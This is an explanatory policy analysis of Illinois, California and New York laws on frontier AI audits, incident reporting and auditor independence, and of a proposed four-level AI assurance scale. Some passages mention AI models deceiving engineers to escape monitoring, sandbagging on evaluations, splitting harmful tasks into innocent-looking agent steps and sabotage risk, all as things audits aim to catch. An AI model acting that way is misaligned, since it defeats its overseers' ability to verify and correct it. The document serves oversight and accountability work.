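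Three technology trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, partly because they said certified auditors, audit methods and settled safety standards did not yet exist. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports these objections but argues that they are weak. It notes that the audit duty starts 18 months after the signing, predicts that the law will create a market for expertise, and describes the audit as modest because it checks a company against its own published framework. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill.

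The last of these replies is the best, because an auditor can find out whether a company ran a promised test without settling the science of dangerous capabilities. It is less certain that demand will produce good methods. New York City's law created demand for bias audits, and many of the auditors still got the arithmetic wrong. Frontier auditors have the added difficulty that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

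The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that the state's Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers much of the Act, issue non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. This would take few resources, and the agency has until 2028 to do so.

### Who sees the full report

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. Both offices may also request access to the report, but the Act lets the developer keep the redactions. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. Another clause exempts unredacted copies held by the state from public-records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials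 to obtain one occasionally, perhaps through a lawsuit. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

The developer makes the redactions and may remove what it must to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. If an auditor found a technique that defeats the safeguards against weapons advice, the company would be right to withhold it from the public. But the most alarming findings will often have the strongest case for secrecy, and an official who reads only the redacted copy can't tell whether a deletion was justified or merely convenient for the developer.

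It is hard to see why the state accepted this. The same two offices already handle confidential incident reports, and the Act restricts which of their staff may read reports about internal use. Officials could read the full audit under similar restrictions.

### Five reports and their readers

The audit report is one of five documents through which information about a large developer reaches outsiders under the Act.

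| Report | When | Who reads it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | From 2028; reviewed yearly, with material changes published within 30 days | The public | What the company promises, and whether it later weakens the promise |
| Transparency report | At or before the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public | Intended uses and restrictions; for large developers, also summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement |
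| Internal-use summary | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | The state agency, in confidence | Risks from models that the company uses but may not have released |
| Incident report | Within 72 hours; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The agency and the Attorney General; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | That something has already gone wrong |
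| Audit report | Yearly | The public and the state, both in redacted form | Whether the company did what Section 10 and its framework require |

A company might finish a model in January, use it internally to write code, and release it in June. The public would first learn of the model's risks from the transparency report in June. By then, the state agency should have received at least one summary of risks from internal use, though the agency relies on the company's assessment for its contents. If the model deceived the company's engineers in March to escape monitoring, an incident report might be due within 72 hours. The auditor reviews all this afterwards, possibly a year later, but is the only one of these outsiders with a right to compare the company's statements with its internal records.

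The incident reports will miss a good deal because the definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts only if it leads to death or injury. A loss of control counts only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can trigger a report without hurting anyone, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke deception and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Break-ins that injure nobody can easily fall outside these categories, and OpenAI's Hugging Face breach fell outside reporting duties.

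The Act also bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing staff responsible for handling safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the authorities. One clause is meant to exempt these reports from public-records requests, but it mistakenly cites Section 30 instead of Section 20, which contains the whistleblower rules. A court would probably apply the exemption to Section 20 anyway, but employees worried about disclosure might want the legislature to correct the error.

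### California and New York

Illinois borrowed most of these requirements from two earlier laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to KPMG. All three laws use the same $500 million threshold for their heaviest duties and require published frameworks, reports on new models, risk assessments and incident reports. DLA Piper finds that Illinois generally adopted the stricter version where the other two differ.

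| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | $1 million for each | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower protections in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Disclosure statement and fees | No | Yes | Yes |
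| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement too. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says it was dropped during months of negotiation in which industry had heavy influence. California's proposed Assure Act would put outside safety auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

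*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should carry out SB 53, gives the clearest account of the reasoning behind all three laws. Regulating AI too early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Because companies have most of the expertise, they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

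Checks on developers are the less developed part of these laws. Singer and colleagues say that California still has to decide how detailed frameworks must be and how officials should sort information about incidents. They also want the state to strengthen its supply of evaluators and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Illinois has acted on the supply of evaluators, but it leaves the closest checking to an auditor whom the developer selects and pays, while officials work from a redacted copy.

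### Auditing a weak promise

The usual complaint about the Illinois audit is that a company writes the rules it will be judged by. For example, one developer might promise to test every model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and to hold back any model that helps novices beyond a stated level. Another might write only that it may seek expert advice on biological risk where appropriate. If the first developer skips one test the following year, its audit report will show a material deviation and it could face a fine. The second could go the whole year without consulting an expert and still comply with what it wrote.

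This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights observes that several laboratories already publish commitments too loose to audit, and urges other states to set substantive standards for what a framework must contain. Illinois law requires a framework to address ten topics, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, secures unreleased models and manages risk from internal use. But the developer need only describe how it "approaches" each topic, and it is unclear whether an auditor could fail a developer for a thin description.

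Defenders of the Act can point to its ban on materially false or misleading statements, which the audit covers because the ban is in Section 10. Suppose the second developer tells the public that its model offers no meaningful help with biological weapons, while an internal study found that novices did twice as well with it. An auditor with access to the study should report the contradiction, however vague the framework is. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so it would not cover an honest misjudgement.

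The assessment of internal controls is a further safeguard because an auditor can ask who is able to stop a release, whether that person has ever done so, and what happened when staff objected. Readers can learn something about the company from the answers even if its written promises are weak. How much they learn depends on the auditor, since the Act doesn't define "internal controls" and DLA Piper reads the passage on senior personnel as being about implementing the framework. Developers must also publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days, which makes it awkward to weaken a promise just before an audit.

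These replies leave most of the objection unanswered, because they deal only with companies that mislead the public or fail to organise themselves. A company that openly promises little, and keeps its promise with a well-run compliance department, should still pass the audit.

### Evidence from an internal audit department

An outside auditor who visits once a year depends on the company's own records. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose a department that would, among other duties, test those records throughout the year. Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board, which gives them some protection from the managers they examine. Banks and listed companies routinely have them. Gomez and colleagues found many outside tests of particular model abilities at frontier developers, and some security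 certificates, but little evidence that anyone checked compliance with the developers' safety frameworks as a whole.

AI audits can work at three levels. Model-level audits examine, for instance, whether a test for dangerous capabilities measures what it should. System-level audits examine logs, access controls and incident response. Governance-level audits examine who decides on a release and what information they have. Governance audits cost the least and their findings stay valid longest, but they can miss problems at the other two levels. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies, but known security holes stayed open. An Illinois auditor who relied on policy documents and interviews with executives could miss similar problems.

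Several of the tests that Gomez and colleagues suggest would produce evidence for the Illinois audit:

- Compare the cryptographic fingerprint of the model that passed the safety tests with that of the model the company released. This would expose the developer that kept training for three weeks after testing.
- Read the unredacted minutes of the board and its risk committee, and look for releases that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns.
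- Ask for documented cases in which the framework stopped or changed a release. If there are none after several years, the framework may not be influencing decisions.

In their sample audit finding, the company's normal retention rules deleted important conversation logs before anyone had investigated an incident. This is a good argument for having someone on site, because an internal auditor might have had the retention period changed in time, while an outside auditor arriving months later could report only that the evidence was gone. Gomez and colleagues cite an average of about 110 days between major model releases, so a yearly audit would look back at roughly three of them. They favour yearly reviews of governance, more frequent reviews of fast-changing risks, and automatic monitoring of some systems.

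They prefer to staff internal audits with a permanent chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. Employees can examine very sensitive material without its leaving the company's secure systems, but outsiders may suspect the company of judging itself too leniently. The Illinois auditor could reduce that suspicion by repeating a sample of the internal tests, as financial auditors do with the work of a client's internal auditors.

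The study describes this design but doesn't report on any frontier developer that has tried it. Legal caution could also make it harder to carry out. Cooley warns companies that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege. A company that ran its internal audits through its lawyers might refuse to show the results to the outside auditor, and the Illinois Act does not specify whether it could.

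### If Congress passes its own law

At the signing, according to the Daily Herald, Pritzker said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation". To allow for such legislation, the Act requires the state agency to list federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that require independent audits, address catastrophic risk in an equivalent way, and have incident-reporting rules at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead. If it breaks them, it also violates the Illinois Act.

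The audit condition is stricter than Illinois's own audit clause. It requires federal audits to cover both the assessment of catastrophic risk and the reporting of critical incidents, but the Illinois audit doesn't cover incident reporting. A federal law that copied Section 10 word for word might therefore fail to qualify.

Congress could also override the state laws. OpenAI has proposed writing the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then barring states from making their own, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) calls "reverse federalism". The original FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte and colleagues introduced in July 2026, aimed at uniform national rules on audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure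 that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supported parts of the bill in September, including the audit requirement. The same week, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders, also asking for mandatory independent audits. But they wanted the government to set the safety standards and the states to keep the right to go further.

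The states' position has since strengthened. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious federal proposals as of 4 December 2026, none of which would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act, now under Representative Lori Trahan, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would both rely on independent verification organisations. MONITOR would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet government standards.

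None of the three has become law. SAFE would address the complaint about self-written rules most directly, but most of it would take effect 18 months after passage. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those provisions would start in July 2028, after the Illinois audit duty begins. SAFE also might not satisfy the Illinois equivalence clause, which calls for "independent third-party audits" and does not specify whether government evaluators count.

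Developers may hire auditors sooner under a White House agreement. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement is not binding, according to *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports that the parties have yet to define the "key areas" that the companies' new internal controls will monitor. The companies could keep the same auditors for Illinois in 2028, but those auditors would have to meet the Act's rules on competence and financial interests.

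## California: who may audit AI, and against which standards

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about the people who audit AI. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and, from 1 January 2029, bars anyone not on it from conducting certain audits. Senate Bill 813 sets up a voluntary scheme under which the state designates expert assessors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs).

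Neither California law requires companies to have an audit, though the state will have a list of auditors. Illinois requires the largest developers to hire an auditor but keeps no such list. *SB 813* (2026), a July 2026 staff analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that California had not yet enacted any bill requiring independent AI audits, despite numerous attempts, and attributes this mainly to the lack of agreed rules on who may audit and how. Legislators then rewrote both bills before passing them, so accounts from before late August 2026 may describe provisions that never became law.

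### What counts as a covered audit

The registry applies only to "covered AI audits". The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines these as audits that assess the "internal controls, processes, or systems" an AI system needs in order to comply with state law.

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow its own published safety framework. If the developer hires a firm to check whether its release procedures follow that framework, the work is a covered audit. If it hires a laboratory to find out whether its model can help someone make a pathogen, the work is probably not a covered audit, because the laboratory is testing the model rather than the company's controls. When an auditor reruns a safety test to check whether the company did it properly, the work falls between these two cases.

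The 2025 draft applied only to audits that a state statute required. California had no such statute at the time, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), so the registry would have covered no audits. The final definition also covers voluntary audits.

The new wording may cover too much. It bars any unregistered "person" from conducting a covered audit, and the definition of a covered audit is not limited to audits by outsiders. Read literally, the wording would require a developer's internal audit department to register, even though the department could never meet the requirement to be independent of the auditee. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended this, and the Government Operations Agency, which will run the registry, can clarify the rule by regulation.

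### What registration involves

An auditor registers by paying an annual fee and sending the agency its contact details, a list of the California laws it audits under, any certifications it holds, and a description of its procedures. There is no exam or minimum experience. The law requires the members of each audit team to have the necessary expertise between them, but the agency does not have to check this before issuing a registration number. The agency must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement, but auditors have to display the number in their advertising, and some customers will surely mistake it for a licence.

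The 2025 draft would have made auditors describe their procedures in enough detail for an outsider to judge whether they met recognised standards. The final law requires only references to the standards they use and a description of the basis for any claims of accuracy, with trade secrets removed.

The rules for the audit report are better. It must give the scope, the results and the evidence for them, possible remedies for each deficiency, and whether the developer followed its own safety protocols. It must also list anything the auditor could not examine, such as incident logs the developer withheld. The auditor signs and dates a statement that the audit met the law's requirements, so an auditor who conceals a conflict of interest will be signing a false statement. In the 2025 draft, the signature certified only that the audit was complete.

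An auditor in California doesn't have to give its report to anyone except the company it audited. This weakens enforcement, because the agency investigates after it receives a complaint. Few people will know enough to make one, and a company that got a lenient audit has no reason to. Illinois at least makes developers publish a summary of the findings.

The auditor's own staff are the most likely source of complaints. Under the law, a registered auditor may not stop employees from reporting the firm's violations to the agency, the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for doing so. This would protect a junior auditor who reported that her manager had told her to delete a finding. If she reported the developer for breaking the law, she would have to rely on other statutes. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, TechNet and other trade groups called the clause unnecessary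 because existing laws already protect whistleblowers. Some duplication seems acceptable because the agency has so few other ways to hear about a bad audit.

A violation is grounds for removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General. The agency must first give written notice and a reasonable chance to correct or contest the problem. AB 1405 sets no fines of its own.

Licensed accountants must register too, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on reports and independence if they follow their profession's code of conduct and attestation standards. The California Board of Accountancy investigates violations by accountants. This makes some sense, since accountants already have detailed rules and a body that can take away their licences. But the exemption also covers any further independence standards the agency adopts. If the agency found that AI auditors were too close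 to their clients and tightened the rules, accounting firms would not have to change their practices.

The fee may also favour big accounting firms. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) cites the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees covered all of that and 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme but does not require them to cover it, so the legislature could reduce the burden on small firms by funding part of the scheme.

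### Moving between auditor and auditee

The employment rule changed more than any other part of AB 1405.

| | Earlier draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the auditee after an audit | Barred for 12 months | Allowed as soon as the person's work on the audit ends; until then the person may not seek, negotiate or accept a job there |
| Auditing a former employer | Barred for 12 months | Barred for 12 months only if the person had material responsibility for, or took a material part in, the subject of the audit |

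An engineer who leaves a developer's safety-testing team may not audit that team's work for a year, but a colleague from the billing department could join the audit at once. An auditor may apply for a job with the developer as soon as the audit ends, whereas the earlier draft required a one-year wait.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the longer bars were meant to prevent collusion. The narrower rule for former employees is reasonable, since few people understand frontier models and many of them have worked for a developer. The change to the rule on auditors taking jobs with the developer afterwards is harder to defend, because an auditor who hopes for a job has a reason to please the developer during the audit, even if nobody mentions the job until later. A possible reason for the change is that California law generally voids agreements that stop people from taking a new job,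 and the draft had to override that law explicitly.

Voluntary codes have similar gaps. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the independence guidelines of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models. He says their employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. In his fictional example, a man is evaluating a company that his sister co-founded when she offers him a job there at four times his salary.

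AB 1405 would handle that case fairly well. It forbids negotiating for a job during the audit, and a close family tie to the company would probably count as a relationship that impairs independence. But the evaluator also worries that a critical report will mean no further invitations. The California law has no specific rule on this, and Bak-Coleman argues that the Forum's guidelines cannot deal with it either.

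### What a company gains under SB 813

SB 813 makes the Government Operations Agency responsible for setting the criteria for IVOs and deciding which organisations meet them. It must publish the criteria by 1 January 2028. Under the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety. The agency must at least consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system in operation, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and is free of control by the companies it assesses.

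The criteria set requirements for the assessor. Legislators dropped an earlier plan for a state commission that would have written two standards for AI systems themselves, one for minimum legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety. Under the final law, each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The working groups will help to identify existing standards, but two IVOs could still test the same model in different ways and reach different conclusions. Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding and governance, but it need not report what it found at any company.

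In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author calls the framework voluntary and flexible, so companies need a reason to take part. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the 2025 draft offered a strong one. If a certified AI product injured someone, the court would presume that its developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have to prove otherwise. Under the final law, an audit done to one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

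If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and an injured user sues, the developer can show the jury its audit, and the user's lawyer can argue that the auditor never tested medical questions. Courts would often admit such evidence anyway, so the clause probably adds little. It also does not specify who must have done the audit, so an ordinary auditor using the same standard might be as much help in court as an IVO. The main benefit of using an IVO may be commercial, if customers or insurers come to prefer developers that one has assessed.

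The legislature was probably right to drop the presumption. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which sets out eight conditions for effective third-party assessment, warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Letting private certifiers grant a legal shield would carry that risk, because developers would have a strong incentive to look for the least demanding certifier. Without the shield, though, a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to seek certification.

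### Certified management systems

International standards offer another way to qualify auditors. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, records and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to the bodies that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001 and covers, among other things, what their auditors must know about AI. National accreditation bodies can assess the certification bodies, partly by watching them conduct audits.

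A software firm that ranks job applicants could use ISO/IEC 42001 to organise its checks for bias. The firm would decide who is responsible, assess the risk, set a limit, test the tool, record the results and have managers review them. A certification auditor would look at a sample of those records and interview staff. The certificate would be good evidence that the firm has a working procedure and someone in charge of it, which many firms could not show.

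The certificate would be much weaker evidence about the tool. If the firm accepted an impact ratio of 0.70 for women and kept measuring 0.72, it could follow its procedure perfectly while failing the four-fifths rule. The auditor should ask how the firm justified its limit and whether it considered discrimination law, but need not run a bias test. Similarly, a certificate shows that a developer has a process for assessing dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, but not whether its model has them. The firm also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a customer should check that it covers the product.

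An audit can examine both the process and the product. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a rubric that separately rates the maturity of an organisation's process and the quality of the outcomes. The firm in the example would score well on process but badly on outcomes.

A covered audit in California is more like management-system certification than a test of a model, because it concentrates on controls and processes. Auditors may cite ISO standards, among others, when they register. By 2029, many may well choose ISO/IEC 42001, because it already exists and applies to almost any company. California would then have consistent audits of how companies are managed, but these would provide little new information about the models.

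### A public overseer

Financial auditing has stronger supervision. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. The board registers firms that audit listed companies, sets auditing standards, inspects a sample of the firms' work, and can fine or bar them. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years, without waiting for a complaint.

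The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* argues that auditors stake their reputation on every audit they sign, citing Arthur Andersen, which went under because it approved Enron's accounts. The example supports the case for a public overseer at least as well, because the risk to its reputation did not stop Andersen from approving the accounts.

| | AB 1405 registry | SB 813 designation | ISO/IEC 42006 | PCAOB |
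|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who admits auditors | State agency, on receipt of information and a fee | State agency, against published criteria | National accreditation body | The board |
| Where the audit standards come from | Auditors cite existing ones | Applicants propose methods; working groups help to identify standards | ISO/IEC 42001 | The board |
| Who checks their later work | State agency, after a complaint | State agency, which can suspend or end a designation | Accreditation body, at regular intervals | The board's inspectors, at regular intervals |

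A federal proposal resembled the PCAOB more closely than either California law did. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026, would have a federal centre license IVOs, set their conflict-of-interest rules, review the results of their audits, and suspend or revoke their licences. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the draft in its analysis of SB 813. Such a centre would need inspectors who understand frontier models well enough to notice a missing test, but AI companies compete for the same people and can pay them far more.

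### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

None of these schemes stops a company from choosing and paying its own auditor. Under AB 1405, reasonable pay for an audit is not in itself a conflict of interest, and SB 813 lets IVOs charge market rates to the companies they assess. Even under the PCAOB, the listed company pays its auditor, although a board committee does the hiring to keep that decision from the executives who prepared the accounts.

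Auditors' financial dependence on their clients may be a worse problem in AI than in other industries because there are so few large developers. A specialist firm with three developers as equal clients would lose a third of its income if one left, and the developers would know this. SB 813 forbids payment that depends on the audit's result, such as a bonus for a clean report, but it doesn't remove the incentive to report favorably to win the next contract.

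The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, goes somewhat further. It would bar evaluators from having other significant business with frontier AI companies, so that none could give a developer an easy evaluation to win a consulting contract. It also asks each developer to use several evaluators and let them report where they disagree. Each evaluator would then find it harder to leave out a serious problem, since another might publish it, although the developer would still choose all of them.

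Pooled funding would address the payment problem more directly. A common fund, financed by developers or the government, would pay the evaluators. Anthropic suggested both options in June 2026, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The fund would also have to choose the evaluators, because they would still compete to please a developer that could choose them. A fund run by the industry could have the same weakness, so it would be better for a public body to choose them.

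### Registering auditors before the standards exist

From January 2029, a firm will need a registration number to conduct a covered audit, even if no good standard exists for that kind of audit. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". This qualifier, which an earlier version lacked, is realistic, but it also lets an auditor comply in a field that has no standards.

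The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills, arguing that they would create a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported them. AI auditing is still immature. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) finds it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor intends.

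Supporters of the registry answered an earlier version of this complaint. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) pointed out that AI auditing firms already existed, largely because New York City had required employers to audit their hiring software. That shows that a law can create a supply of auditors, but many of the New York audits contained arithmetic errors, which raises doubts about the quality of the auditors' work.

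The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the proposed commission, arguing that no seven people could know enough to set standards for every industry and that established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years. The process the trade groups prefer is slow. It may produce a better standard for hospital software, but major releases of frontier models come every few months, so a standard that takes several years may be out of date when it appears.

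Until there are accepted standards, a registry can help most by letting outsiders see how auditors work. The Senate Judiciary Committee quotes advice from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration that auditors who lack consensus standards should "show their work" so that others can evaluate it. California's registry will publish auditors' general procedures, with redactions, but not their audit reports. The state could learn much more from a few dozen reports, with security-sensitive details removed, than from descriptions that auditors write to attract clients. The legislature would probably have to amend AB 1405 to require this, because the state agency's power to make regulations may not cover it.

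In 2026, Virginia's legislature passed HB 797, which directs a state commission on technology to study the licensing of independent AI auditors and recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027. A licence normally requires proof of competence, so Virginia would have to decide what AI auditors need to know before licensing them.

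## The AI Assurance Levels: how much access an auditor needs

California's register will list who may audit an AI developer, but a registered auditor could still see very little of the company. Researchers divide access to a model into three broad kinds. With black-box access, an auditor sends the model inputs and reads its outputs, as any customer can. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word. White-box access covers everything, including the weights and each intermediate step of the calculation. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports that company teams typically have white-box access, trusted outside auditors grey-box access, and independent researchers only black-box access.

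*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels combine how much access the auditor has, how long and broad the audit is, and how much the auditor takes on trust. Nearly 50 people wrote the proposal, and several work for organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that test frontier models and would gain from more demand for audits.

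### What a frontier audit would examine

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI auditor as an outsider who verifies a developer's safety and security claims and judges its conduct and technology against relevant standards. Such an auditor needs "deep, secure access to non-public information". The main complaint about the Illinois audit is that a company can promise little and pass. Judging against standards answers that complaint, because the auditor would also compare the company with industry best practice. This only helps if a best practice exists, and Brundage and colleagues concede that nobody has yet written detailed criteria that the whole field accepts.

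The audit would cover four kinds of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as a criminal using the model for a cyberattack
- unintended behaviour, such as an AI agent deleting important files
- failures of information security, such as the theft of a model's weights
- "emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or encouragement of self-harm

Brundage and colleagues checked this list against the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database. The only incidents that fell outside it involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did no serious harm. The list deliberately leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. It is still broader than California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, neither of which covers the social category, according to the proposal's own comparison.

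The proposal's most useful argument is that auditors should examine the whole company. An auditor can be right about one system and still mislead readers about the developer. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, the public chatbot may have good safeguards while engineers use a more capable model internally with few restrictions. The company may relax a filter the week after the test. A model that refuses every openly harmful request may still do harm inside an agent program that divides the task into innocent-looking steps. Or the company may protect its public interface well but store the weights on a poorly guarded server, where a thief could copy them and run the model without the safeguards.

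Auditors would look at the company's unreleased models and at how it uses its computing hardware. A large amount of unexplained computing could point to an undisclosed training run. Auditors would also ask who is responsible for what, because a document is more credible if its author had no reason to please a manager.

### From AAL-1 to AAL-4

Suppose a developer says that its new model gives novices no meaningful help with biological weapons. An auditor could test that claim at any of the four levels.

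| Level | Duration | Access to models | Rough cost | Readiness expected in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the audited system | $300,000 to $600,000 | Available |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box, for key systems | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box, for all models | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
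| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | White-box, with tamper-evident records | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, a single organisation or small team examines one system. It runs its own biology tests, with the company's filters on and off, and interviews key staff about who reports to whom. It largely takes the company's account of the model's training at face value. The auditor could conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system meaningfully helps novices. It could easily miss an ability that only skilled prompting brings out, and it would learn little about the developer's other models. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some professions would not call this an audit.

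AAL-1 access is labelled black-box, but it includes next-word probabilities and the model's written reasoning, both of which are grey-box under the glossary's definitions. A company that advertises an AAL-1 audit should therefore list what the auditor received.

An AAL-2 auditor spends months on the audit and relies mainly on direct evidence. It sees samples of the training and testing logs, part of the training data, records of past incidents, and the unredacted safety case, the company's structured argument that the system is safe enough. It interviews staff in several departments. It repeats some of the company's own biology tests and looks for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. It also checks that the tested model is the one the public uses. The auditor still assumes that its samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving it. It could report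 that it reproduced the tests and that the company followed its release procedure, but it would probably miss a secret training run.

At AAL-3, everything the company does is in scope. A lead auditor stays for several years, brings in specialists, and follows major decisions as the company makes them. Automated monitoring tracks the models and the use of computing power. Someone other than the developer pays for the audit. The auditor could then state that the company had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. This conclusion depends on whether the monitoring equipment works and whether at least one auditor is honest and competent. A sophisticated fraud involving compromised chips could still succeed.

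AAL-4 borrows from arms control, and its auditors assume the company will cheat whenever it can. Several separately chosen teams make surprise inspections, pay rewards to whistleblowers, and take apart samples of the hardware to look for tampering. Auditors could vouch for the company's compliance even if it tried hard to evade them, unless someone had invented a wholly new method of evasion or broken well-studied cryptography. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

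For now, they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Their glossary equates AAL-2 with what accountants call reasonable assurance.

The Illinois audit does not fit neatly into any level on this scale. It covers the developer's compliance across the whole company, a wider scope than AAL-1, but an auditor entitled only to "materials" might never query the model.

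### Why the higher levels are not ready

Brundage and colleagues say AAL-1 was the highest level reached in practice when they wrote. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers, and assessments rarely lasted more than a few weeks. They consider METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models one of the first to reach AAL-1. METR also read an unredacted version of a safety document so it could comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. As far as they knew, nobody had independently assessed a frontier developer's safety culture.

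AAL-3 and AAL-4 are difficult because they require proof that nothing is missing. An employee can switch off a safety feature in moments or carry a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick. To rule out a secret training run, an auditor would have to account for nearly all of the company's computing power, and the methods for doing so are immature. The information the auditor would need is also often what the company most needs to protect. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, can show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, but they need too much computation to use on frontier systems.

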